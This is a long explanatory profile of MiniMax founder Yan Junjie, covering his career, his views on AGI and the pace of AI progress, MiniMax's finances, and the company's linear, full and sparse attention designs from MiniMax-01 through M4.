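# Yan Junjie of MiniMax on AGI, the pace of AI progress and open models

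## Who Yan Junjie is and why he founded MiniMax

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that builds large AI models. Some of these models write text and code and carry out long tasks with software tools, while others generate video, images, speech and music. Yan started the company at the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work. MiniMax's shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026, when Yan was 36. Inside the company he goes by IO, after a character in the video game Dota 2.

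A model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set by training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, it then practises following instructions, reasoning and completing tasks, often by making many attempts and receiving a reward for the ones that succeed. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference, and every answer uses computing time that somebody has to pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to them. MiniMax sells access too, but it also publishes the weights of many of its models, so anybody with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. Yan generally calls this "open source", though "open weights" is more exact because the training data and much of the code can stay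 private.

Much of what Yan has said about his own life comes from one interview, a November 2026 episode of Scottish Mortgage's podcast *Invest in Progress*. Scottish Mortgage is a British investment trust that bought MiniMax shares at the January listing, and the interviewer, Lawrence Burns, is one of its managers. Yan was recalling these events for a shareholder, years after he knew how they had turned out.

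### Mathematics, GPUs and computer vision

Yan grew up in Henan, a province in central China, in a house with many books. His father taught mathematics. At secondary school Yan taught himself university-level mathematics and computer science. He was drawn by the chance to combine them and solve practical problems with programs, according to the account of the podcast in 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026). He earned a degree in mathematics from Southeast University in 2010 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in 2015, then did postdoctoral research at Tsinghua University. According to MiniMax's *Management Team* page, he has about 200 papers and more than 30,000 citations.

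Yan talks most often about his internship at the search company Baidu, whose deep learning institute he joined in 2014 as a doctoral student. His mentor there was Yu Kai, later of the chip company Horizon Robotics. Two years earlier, a neural network named AlexNet had won ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show, by a wide margin. Yan had already published dozens of papers on computer vision, but the result shook him. He wanted to join a company with a lot of GPUs, the processors that train neural networks, to find out how far the method could go. By his own account, he could use a third of Baidu's GPUs at the peak, and he and another intern came third in the 2014 ImageNet contest.

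Turing Post, in a profile written after the listing, reports instead that he worked on speech recognition at Baidu. The two versions may describe different parts of the same summer. According to the profile, he learned there that accuracy rises smoothly and predictably with more data and computing power. Researchers later named such patterns scaling laws. Yan has said that people at Baidu saw the pattern around 2014 but nothing came of it, which he regrets for China's sake.

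He then spent more than six years at SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells computer vision such as face recognition, and left as a vice president and deputy head of its research institute. According to Turing Post, he saw vision models there turn into projects, then products, then maintenance work. A vision system of that generation did one job, and getting it to recognise something else took new data, more training and engineers to install the result. Each contract therefore brought in money but added another system to maintain, and improvements made for one client did little for the next. Yan now says that before 2022, AI was a component inside other products and its value stayed limited and scattered.

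This business made sense at the time, since no general model existed to sell and project work paid. But it gave SenseTime little reason to pursue a general model, and Yan had begun to think somebody should. He left SenseTime at the end of 2021, just as it was preparing its own Hong Kong listing. In *MiniMax*, an admiring profile, Lin (2026) treats the timing as proof of Yan's conviction.

### The memoir and the founding idea

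Yan's maternal grandfather wanted to write a memoir, but he could not type and found it hard to put the events of his life in order by himself. Despite years of working in AI, Yan had nothing that could help him. Lin dates their conversation to the Spring Festival of 2021, when the grandfather was looking back on eighty years. Yan told Burns that computer vision and speech recognition then served mostly businesses, and that the gap between those uses and what his grandfather needed made him care about the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

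The story has become the company's founding legend, but it is a little too neat to fully explain his decision. According to Turing Post, two technical results also influenced him. In 2019 an OpenAI system that had learned by trial and error beat the best professional teams at Dota 2, a game Yan played. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could take on a new task after reading a few examples, without separate training. GPT-3 was directly relevant to the trouble at SenseTime. If one model can translate, summarise and help with a memoir on request, its maker can train it once and sell it to everybody, and each improvement reaches every user.

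In *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, a January 2026 interview by 杨 for the newspaper Global Times, Yan says he set three rules on the first day: serve users directly, sell internationally and let technology lead. The rules rested on his claim that in the age of AGI the real product is the model. On this view, MiniMax supplies intelligence whether a user receives a paragraph, a video clip or a voice, and the app around it matters less. Yan wanted to sell internationally because he expects AGI to become infrastructure for all of humanity.

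Yan gave two reasons for starting with consumers. The first was the mission that AGI must serve ordinary people, including old people and children. The second was data. He argued that ordinary users ask for messy and varied things, which a general model needs to learn from, while business customers pull a model toward narrow, predictable tasks. Yet he also rejects the mobile internet rule that more users make a better product, and says MiniMax does not optimise for the number of people who open its apps each month. These views are compatible if the variety of use matters and the volume does not. But then a company could learn what it needs from a modest number of users, so the mission would have to be the main justification for a mass consumer business.

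By Lin's reading of the annual results, consumer apps brought in about two thirds of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of 4.7%, compared with 69.4% on sales to businesses and developers. In the first half of 2026, businesses and developers supplied 63.4% of revenue, so the company no longer leads with consumers. These customers mainly paid for API access to MiniMax's standard models rather than for custom systems, so the lesson from SenseTime has held up well. The international plan has too. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) noted that sales outside mainland China made up about 73% of revenue in 2025, and their share was 60.8% in the first half of 2026.

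Yan's other large bet was to develop text, images, speech, music and video at once. He admits that when he started he did not know what form the eventual model would take. He chose to build up every line and merge them when the technology allowed, because he thought varied data makes a model more capable and scaling would eventually require it. He conceded to Burns that early progress might have been faster with a single line. Dividing the work was still causing problems in 2026. *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利* (陈, 2026) reports that after the language model M3 disappointed, Yan complained that only one department had been working on language models, and he put the whole company onto them.

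In a July 2025 speech published by MiniMax (2025), Yan called the slogan "Intelligence with Everyone" the company's founding vision. He is particular about the word "with" because users, developers and researchers are supposed to help make the intelligence as well as receive it, much as the grandfather would have written the book together with the machine.

Yan has given two explanations of the company's name. In January 2026 he traced it to the minimax rule of game theory, under which a player chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad, and said he liked the tension in the word. By November he was explaining it as "mini" for the lowest possible inference cost and "max" for the highest possible intelligence. The later explanation fits the company's 2026 strategy better than it fits anything on record from 2021, which is a reason to treat his other accounts of his original intentions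 with some care.

### Glow, Talkie, Xingye and the backers

Yan has called his early meetings with investors painful, and some of them took him for a fraud. The first to commit included the venture firm Yunqi Capital and miHoYo, the studio behind the video game *Genshin Impact*, which had a use for characters that could hold a conversation. Tencent and Alibaba joined in later rounds. *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) reports that shortly before the listing Alibaba held 13.7%, miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%. Alibaba and Tencent also compete with MiniMax, since both train large models of their own.

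MiniMax spent its first year on computing infrastructure and early versions of its language, image and audio models. It released Glow, an app in which users chatted with virtual companions, as an experiment to see how the models behaved with real people. By Yan's account, Glow soon had several million users, far more than his team had expected.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yan was already sure that AGI was worth attempting but unsure when it would come. ChatGPT's reception convinced him that MiniMax had to expand its infrastructure, data and models sooner and in larger steps than he had planned. The company also continued its companion business, releasing two successors to Glow in 2023, Talkie for users abroad in June and Xingye for China in September. According to Turing Post, Talkie had 17 million downloads in the first eight months of 2024, close to the 19 million of its American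 rival Character.AI. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo, launched in 2024 and became its other well-known consumer product.

By then journalists were grouping MiniMax with Zhipu, Moonshot and Baichuan among the "AI tigers", the Chinese start-ups building general models from scratch. Lists of the tigers name either four or six companies. Yan says his staff set MiniMax apart. In the January 2026 interview he described a "grassroots" team of about 400 people, with an average age of 29, no Silicon Valley stars and nobody hired away at an extravagant price. He claimed they did the work of a thousand people, helped by AI agents that write code and screen job applications. Product managers have to understand algorithms and be able to code a demonstration.

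The careers of his senior staff only partly support his account of a grassroots start. Zhao Pengyu, who leads language model research at 29, joined in 2023 from a job in recommendation algorithms at a streaming technology company. But Yan had been a vice president of SenseTime, and he recruited senior staff from there. Yun Yeyi, the chief operating officer, had been SenseTime's head of strategy, and Zhou Yucong, who leads research on visual models, had worked at SenseTime and Huawei. By 30 June 2026 the company had 568 full-time employees, still few for the range of models it makes.

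### Money and the share price

When Yan talks about costs and progress, he is also talking about MiniMax, a listed company that loses money. The yearly figures below come from MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the figures for 2026 come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Adjusted net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
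| 2022 | none | $73.7m | $12.2m |
| 2023 | $3.5m | $269.2m | $89.1m |
| 2024 | $30.5m | $465.2m | $244.2m |
| 2025 | $79.0m | $1,871.6m | $250.9m |
| January–June 2026 | $116.6m | $358.0m | $293.0m |

The adjusted loss is the better guide because it leaves out items such as pay in shares and changes in the book value of the early investors' preferred stock. Those changes in book value inflated the 2025 loss but used no cash. Even so, MiniMax lost more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Research and development alone cost $296.9 million in that half-year, about two and a half times revenue. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at that pace.

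Sales seem to have jumped afterwards. On the podcast Yan put the annualised revenue run rate for August 2026 above $800 million, with more than 80% of it from business customers. This run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so August brought in about $67 million, more than half of what the company had earned in the previous half-year. That is very fast growth if it lasts, but one month cannot show whether it will, and the figure excludes the cost of delivering the sales. Yan gave Burns no date for turning a profit. When asked the same thing in Beijing a few months earlier, he said the industry's main problem was still "how to accelerate development", according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (June 2026), which covers the company's plan for a second listing in mainland China.

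MiniMax's shares rose sharply after listing in January 2026 but have since fallen below their offer price. They were offered at HK$165, closed their first day at HK$345 and were at HK$752.50 on 2 March, after the first annual results. Their peak was HK$1,330. On 8 November 2026, *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026), a report on the podcast, gave the price as HK$156, down 88% from the peak, and the company's value as HK$54.9 billion. By then Scottish Mortgage, which had bought shares at the listing, had a small loss on them. A month later, at an event for MiniMax's business partners, Yan showed a chart of the company's year that he had found on social media and said it was like watching several episodes of a short drama serial (凤凰网科技, *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年*, 2026).

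## What Yan means by AGI and how fast he thinks it is coming

When Yan founded MiniMax, he thought of AGI as a machine that could help anybody with anything, including an old man who wanted to write his memoir. By November 2026 he was describing a machine that would change science. He told Burns that AGI will have arrived when AI can develop new theories and when scientific breakthroughs "mostly depend on AI", as Scottish Mortgage put it in the episode notes.

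### From the average person to the scientist

In the years between, Yan used the term loosely. He came closest to defining a threshold in an account of AI's development that Turing Post reported after the listing. He said that from 2023 to 2026, general models were good enough to be products in their own right but still made errors 20–30% of the time. He expected the real turning point to come when errors fall to about 3% and AI reliably outperforms the average person. People would then spend more time with AI than with apps built on recommendation feeds.

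The 2026 test is harder, since an AI could outperform the average person at everything without ever producing a theory. It is also narrower, because an AI that transformed physics would pass even if it were useless to Yan's grandfather.

Skill at operating a computer, however great, is not enough to meet Yan's test for AGI, but other people use different tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to the AGI era. 范 (2026), in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*, agreed that the model was beginning to fit the definition, because it could plan a whole job and carry it out by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.

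Yan has not said how anybody would check his test. One way would be to list a field's most important results over a year and ask whether people could have reached each of them about as quickly without AI. If they couldn't have for more than half, breakthroughs in that field mostly depend on AI. But that dependence wouldn't show that AI is intelligent, since nearly all of science already depends on computers and nobody considers them intelligent for that reason. The requirement that AI develops the theories is therefore more important, and it is harder to judge. Somebody has to decide what counts as a theory, and how much of it came from the people who chose the problem and guided the machine.

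Mathematics came close to passing in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI also appeared that month.

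Judging by the most famous results of that autumn, mathematics already depends on AI for breakthroughs. It is less clear whether AI has developed new mathematical theories. Proofs answer existing questions rather than supplying the new concepts and questions that a theory does, though a new construction goes some way toward that. Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas a theory in biology has to wait for experiments. Yan's test applies to science as a whole, which has not passed it. 字母榜 reports that in the November conversation he placed both Chinese and American models at an early stage on the road to AGI.

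Yan has given no date for reaching AGI. In January 2026 he told Global Times that the next breakthrough would be an AI researcher, meaning AI that does AI research. He said this would require independent exploration, larger-scale reinforcement learning and models that learn by themselves. He added that some people in the industry expected disruptive developments in 2027. The newspaper announced disruptive developments for 2027 in its subheading for this part of the interview, making a view he attributed to others look like his own forecast.

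### Error rates as the measure of progress

Yan has been more willing to put numbers on progress than on AGI. Sun (2024) reports in *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* that, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024, Yan said Chinese models had error rates of around 60–70%, against 30–40% for OpenAI's GPT-4. He wanted to reach single digits within six months to a year through more efficient training, new network structures and better alignment. Sun names no test behind the percentages, so they are best read as Yan's rough estimate of how often a model failed its user.

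He argued that a model has to become reliable before it can truly help people with their work. Someone who knows a third of the answers are wrong has to check all of them, which uses up much of the time saved. Errors also compound when a model works through many steps. If each step fails with probability *p* and a single failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Yan.

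| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 1% | 82% |

At GPT-4's supposed error rate, a 20-step task would almost certainly fail. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would look like a small improvement to someone asking single questions, but it more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks that succeed. Reducing errors is therefore still worthwhile after a chatbot seems good enough.

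The formula is too pessimistic about agents because an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. In a demonstration for the release of M4 in December 2026, MiniMax had the model build a desktop web browser from an empty folder. The job took 24 hours and more than 4,000 calls to software tools, according to 凤凰网科技. If each call had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing beyond repair, the formula would give M4 about a 2% chance of finishing. Companies pick their own demonstrations, but a run of that length is hard to explain unless the model was repairing its errors. Yan's 2024 measure leaves this ability out. By November 2026 he was paying attention to it, and he told Burns that agents next need to set their own goals over long tasks and verify the results.

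He missed the 2024 target. The longer deadline passed in July 2025, but he later put error rates at 20–30% for the whole period up to 2026. Error rates are higher on harder tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which gives agents tasks to do at a computer's command line, M4 scored 56% and its predecessor M3 only 2%, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Test makers replace their questions as models improve, so M4 would surely do much better on whatever Yan had in mind in 2024. But he wanted single-digit error rates so that AI could take on real work, and MiniMax's best model still fails 44% of the time on work of this kind.

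### Whether users make models better

At the same 2024 conference, Yan welcomed the price war among Chinese AI companies. He said that lower prices meant more users and longer use, and that the extra traffic would help companies find better business models. MiniMax was trying to reach more users at the time.

Six months later he was attacking this kind of thinking. He made his main case against it in a January 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost (晚点). As quoted in English in KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), he called it a "massive misconception" that "more users equals faster model improvement", and said companies were spending enormous sums on traffic because of it. KrASIA put the advertising bill for China's ten leading AI apps at about $210 million. Yan was talking about the whole Chinese industry, but his criticism also applied to MiniMax's earlier pursuit of growth.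 Its companion app Talkie had reached 29.77 million monthly users the month before the interview.

Yan thinks that better models attract users, but that having more users does not improve the models. People join a social network for the other people on it, so it gets better as it grows. A language model gains much less from another million users, since most of them ask for things it can already do, and a chat log rarely contains the right answer to something it cannot do. In his July 2025 WAIC speech, published by MiniMax, Yan said he thought the useful training signal was coming from coding tools, agent systems and sandbox games, where models were practising on tasks with clear goals and reinforcement learning could keep improving them. A company can build such environments without having any users.

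There is a good case against Yan's position, and some of his own statements support it. He told Burns that feedback from developers who build on MiniMax's open models shows what the models can do and what they lack, and that this is the most direct way openness helps research. Those developers are users too. Turing Post also reports his view that model quality converges much faster than ecosystems do. If so, a technical lead will not last long, and a company that already has customers can keep them while it catches up on quality. This favours Alibaba and ByteDance, which can put a model in front of far more people than MiniMax. Customers also pay for the computing that trains the next model.

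By March 2026, Yan was counting usage as part of an AI platform's value. On the call about MiniMax's annual results, he defined that value as intelligence density multiplied by token throughput (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so throughput measures how much the platform is used. Under this formula, even a very intelligent model is worth nothing if nobody uses it. This does not contradict the LatePost interview, because usage adds to the platform's value without making the model more intelligent, but it makes distribution as important to the business as intelligence. MiniMax had also changed the evidence it preferred. In LongPort's *When the model begins to grow into a platform*, its head of product says that the simplest thing to look at is which models users are willing to pay for.

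MiniMax's record partly supports the claim that better models bring users. In February 2026 the company released M2.5, a model for coding and office work. Dolphin Research's *MiniMax (Trans)* (2026), a transcript of the results call, reports that daily token use that month was more than six times December's level. But M2.5 was also very cheap, at one dollar for an hour of continuous output at 100 tokens per second, according to the company's announcement, so price may have attracted as many customers as quality did. Token counts also exaggerate growth in users. Yan said at WAIC in 2025 that a chatbot conversation used a few thousand tokens, while a single agent session could use millions.

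The summer of 2026 fits the claim less well. M3 came out on 1 June and disappointed, yet monthly revenue had jumped by August. A good model may still have caused the jump, since the video model H3 came out on 31 July to a much better reception. But Yan has not said how much of August's revenue each model brought in.

His claim that users do not improve models looks stronger. By January 2026 MiniMax had served more than 212 million people, yet five months later it released a language model that failed nearly every task on Terminal-Bench. M4, released six months after M3, was far better, which MiniMax attributes to reorganised research and rebuilt infrastructure. The improvement is not explained by a surge of new chat users. 范 complains that MiniMax released a text model in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, but never turned its early start into a technical lead. Its large audience did not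 help it gain one. Still, people chatting with virtual companions were unlikely to teach a model to program. Professional programmers might, and MiniMax's record does not rule that out.

Also in July 2024, Yan told Sun that a "killer app" for AI, on the level of WeChat or TikTok, was at least three years away, which means July 2027 at the earliest. He was too cautious if the standard is the number of users, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by 2025. But he later proposed that AI would have to take more of people's time than recommendation feeds do, and by that standard the forecast may still hold. MiniMax has not produced an app that meets either standard.

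### A certainty without a date

TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) reported from WAIC in July 2025 that Yan considered AGI inevitable. His wording is a little softer in MiniMax's English text of the speech: "We believe AGI will become a reality". He did not define AGI in the speech or say when it would come.

Yan argued that people can learn and work only so fast, while AI has no such limit, and that better models help their makers build even better ones. At MiniMax, AI already "supported or generated" over 70% of the code and 90% of the data analysis. A year earlier, people had labelled data by supplying the answers that models learned from, but by 2025 models handled the basic labelling and people concentrated on teaching them how to reason. Yan concluded that AI was improving rapidly, with no limit in sight.

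These are good reasons to expect further progress, but they do not make AGI certain. Progress could have a limit that is not yet apparent, and gains in coding may not carry over to discovering theories. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret, because "supported" could mean anything from a finished program to an autocompleted line. The prediction has no deadline, so delay cannot prove it wrong.

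A year later, on Friday 10 July 2026, Yan wrote to MiniMax's staff that he would take no salary "until the day we achieve AGI". He also promised to give long-serving employees shares worth 4% of the company over four years, out of his own holding, and to put another 1% into a fund for open-source developers. Early shareholders had been barred from selling for six months after the listing. That lock-up ended the same week, and the shares fell nearly 18% on Thursday, the day before the letter, as Shen (2026) reported in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*. They fell another 12% on Friday morning. The same day, MiniMax announced that it was raising HK$16 billion, about $2 billion, and would spend 80% of the net proceeds on AI infrastructure and model research.

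Yan therefore had to reassure both employees and investors in the letter, and it is weak evidence of how close he thought AGI was. A founder with a large shareholding can go without a salary for decades, but the gift to employees costs him far more, since 4% of the company was worth about HK$2.2 billion even at November's depressed share price. In the full text published by DoNews, he wrote that people on the industry's front line understand the true pace of the technology better than anyone. He may be right, but outsiders could not check this, and in July the latest public evidence was M3.

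It is also unclear who Yan means by "we". DoNews took him to mean MiniMax. If science comes to depend on AI from OpenAI or Google and MiniMax has not achieved AGI, the test Yan gave Burns will be met, but Yan's salary could arguably stay at zero.

### M4 and the AI researcher

The best evidence about pace from inside MiniMax is that early versions of M4 helped to prepare training data, run rounds of reinforcement learning, improve the computing infrastructure and monitor training for the final version. According to 凤凰网科技, about 15% of the computing used for post-training research went to having these models improve themselves and their successors. In its release notes, MiniMax (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, among the tasks at which M4 leads Chinese and open models. Models that do this work are an early form of the AI researcher that Yan in January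 called the next breakthrough.

But the 15% figure measures what MiniMax spent, not how much faster the work went. It would have been just as high if the early models' experiments had been useless. Finding out what the models contributed would take a comparison of similar research done with and without them, which MiniMax has not published. M4 also benefited from the company-wide push that followed M3. MiniMax had begun designing M4 a year before its release and rebuilt about 80% of the company's infrastructure in the meantime.

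According to Yicai, Yan said on 6 December that M4 was probably the best model in China, but that the company had given it only 50 points internally because it was "a small starting point". His boldest prediction that day was that video would become real-time and interactive, perhaps within months. That prediction is fairly safe, because in November he had told Burns about a version of H3, modified by the American company fal.ai, that makes five seconds of video in three seconds, and about developers who were already running live streams that change at viewers' request.

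The next check for language models is M4.1. MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, said on 5 December that it was already in development and that the company had found a way to scale reinforcement learning further. He would promise only that M4.1 would narrow the gap with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, not that it would beat it. M3 and M4 were six months apart, so M4's successor should take less than six months if M4 is speeding up MiniMax's research by much.

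## Keeping up with US labs on limited computing power

MiniMax has to make progress with less computing power than its American rivals. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and American companies attract much more money. According to Stanford figures cited by 汤, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. Yan told Burns that computing power is always a constraint for a Chinese AI company. He plans to keep up by making each answer cheaper to produce.

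### Cheap answers and more practice

In reinforcement learning, a model practises by attempting tasks, and every attempt is inference. Halving the computing power needed for each attempt therefore doubles the practice a model gets on the same computing budget. Yan believes that more practice makes a better model. Burns compared this to two golfers, one of whom pays less for practice balls. Yan told Burns that post-training was becoming more important and that MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system of all, according to 字母榜. In his speech to MiniMax's business partners on 6 December 2026, he called extreme efficiency "the precondition for continuously pushing the frontier of intelligence", 凤凰网科技 reported.

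MiniMax says in its notes on M4 that reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of all its research computing. If that work needed half as much computing, the company could do twice as much of it, or free 15–20% of its research computing for something else.

But American labs can cut their costs too, and MiniMax publishes many of its methods. A lab with ten times the chips and equally efficient methods gets ten times the practice. To have the largest post-training system, MiniMax would need to be efficient enough to make up for having fewer chips. Yan thinks scarcity helps with this because it "made us better engineers and researchers", while a lab with plenty of chips has less reason to economise. He doesn't treat efficiency as a substitute for chips, though. At the December event he invited partners to help MiniMax expand its infrastructure, according to 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司*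 (2026).

Yan applies the same reasoning to prices. He told Burns that AI companies will make a profit by innovating to cut inference costs, not by charging more, which fits with his support for China's price war in 2024. His reasoning is stronger for research than for profit. If every Chinese lab halves its costs and then its prices, customers keep the savings. Alibaba and ByteDance can also sell below cost for longer, because their other businesses can cover the losses. MiniMax is more likely to keep what it saves on its own reinforcement learning, because no competitor can force it to pass those savings on.

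Yan thinks China's leading labs are all looking for efficiency in different places, some in the model's architecture and others in post-training infrastructure. The best-known example is DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025.

### Linear attention in MiniMax-01

Much of MiniMax's work on efficiency has focused on attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the text before it. With full attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. This hardly matters in a short chat, but an agent may need to process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

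MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers. *MiniMax-01* (2025) explains that each of these layers keeps a running summary *S*, a table of numbers whose size never changes. Each token *t* adds to the summary: *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ, where *k* and *v* are lists of numbers computed from the token. The layer then multiplies the summary by a third list, the query *q*, to get its output, *q*ₜᵀ*S*ₜ. The work per token stays the same regardless of the text's length. Every eighth layer uses full attention, which can still look up exact details.

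The model is also a mixture-of-experts. Each layer has 32 subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to two of them, so the model uses only 45.9 billion of its 456 billion parameters for any one token. In an earlier MiniMax test, a mixture-of-experts with 2 billion active parameters out of 24 billion did significantly better than a conventional 7-billion-parameter model with the same computing budget. MiniMax chose the final model's size so that a single machine with eight GPUs could process more than a million tokens.

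### M1 and the $534,700 training run

M1, released in June 2025, is MiniMax-01's language model with further training in reasoning. To keep training stable, standard reinforcement learning algorithms stop learning from tokens whose probability has shifted too far since the model wrote them. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this excluded rare but important words such as "However" and "Wait", at which a model turns back to check its reasoning. MiniMax's own algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight given to such tokens but still learns from them. In a test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched a rival algorithm, DAPO, in half the training steps. The test covered only one model and one mathematics contest, but MiniMax was still using CISPO for M4.

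M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent. Sternlicht (2025), in *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model*, compared this cost with estimates of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4o. The article's headline put M1's cost at 200 times less than GPT-4's.

The comparison is misleading because the $534,700 covered only the last stage of training. MiniMax had already pre-trained the original model, continued pre-training it on another 7.5 trillion tokens and taught it from worked examples. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and cost the same to rent, the 7.5 trillion tokens alone would have cost roughly $3 million, more than five times the advertised figure. The original pre-training, failed experiments and salaries would add to that. M1 may well have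 been much cheaper than GPT-4o, but these figures are not enough to tell by how much.

*MiniMax-M1* estimates that M1 needs about a quarter of the computing that DeepSeek's R1 needs to write 100,000 tokens. This is a theoretical count of operations, and the advantage is smaller for shorter answers.

### M2's return to full attention

Four months later MiniMax gave up linear attention. M2 uses full attention in every layer, and users asked why the company had gone back. MiniMax (2025) explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the mixture of linear and full attention had looked just as good as full attention on the tests of 2024. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts. Linear attention's fixed-size summary could plausibly cause this weakness, since it has to lose some information as the text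 grows.

MiniMax built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to pass, but could not tell which other weaknesses its tests were missing. Harder tests also took more computing to give a reliable result, which was a problem for a company that wanted more efficient attention because it was short of computing power. The software was also immature. Chat and coding services save money by storing the processed beginning of a conversation and reusing it, which linear attention did not yet support well.

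*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) supports the decision with figures for a different shortcut, sliding-window attention, in which some layers process only the most recent text. On a task that involves finding the most common words in a text, the hybrid and full-attention models both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 72 and the full-attention model scored 90. The results on agent tasks were mixed, and Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls the outcome "more nuanced than a simple win for full attention". The figures support full attention for long texts, but they don't show how badly linear attention did.

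M2 instead saved computing power by being small. Of its 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion are active, about a fifth as many as in M1. MiniMax charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. But *Open-Weights Coding Leader* notes that M2 used 120 million tokens on the tests of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, as many as any other model there. So the low price per token made M2 look cheaper than it was for a whole task.

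### Sparse attention and Chinese chips

MiniMax tried a third approach with M3, released in June 2026. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small index scores all the earlier tokens and rates each block by its highest-scoring token. The model then applies ordinary attention to only 16 blocks, always including the current one, so it attends to at most 2,048 tokens even in a text of a million. Unlike a running summary, sparse attention leaves the earlier text intact, so the model can still find an exact detail if the index picks the right block.

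In a test model with 109 billion parameters, sparse attention performed about as well as full attention. For a text of a million tokens, it cut attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4. The index still has to scan the whole text, which limits the saving. The actual speedup on H800 chips was smaller, at 14.2 times for reading the input and 7.6 times for producing output.

M4, released in December 2026, uses a new version called MSA2, which is designed mainly to save memory. A model stores intermediate results for each token it has processed in the KV cache, which normally sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor. HBM is in short supply in China. MSA2 cuts the cache per token to a quarter of its previous size, and a companion system moves most of what remains to solid-state drives (SSDs), which hold far more data but are much slower. The system hides the delay by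 predicting which blocks a layer will need and fetching them while the chip is still computing the previous layer.

This helps M4 run on Chinese chips, including Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. MiniMax claims that, at 100 tokens per second for each user, M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of its rival Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 model on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has half the GB300's high-bandwidth memory and 13% of its computing power.

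The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it cannot show that Huawei's chip is better than Nvidia's. M4 might be even faster on a GB300. The Kimi figure also comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which may not have tuned Kimi as carefully as MiniMax tuned M4. MiniMax itself attributes M4's speed to the model's architecture. If the result holds up, it is still useful to Yan. Producing text one token at a time depends heavily on how fast data moves in and out of memory, so a weaker chip can do the job well if the model needs little memory.

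The table includes M3's figures from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01, M1 | January, June 2025 | 456bn | 45.9bn (10%) | Linear in 7 of 8 layers |
| M2 | October 2025 | 229.9bn | 9.8bn (4.3%) | Full |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428bn | 23bn (5.4%) | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |
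| M4 | December 2026 | 2,740bn | 66bn (2.4%) | Sparse in all 68 layers |

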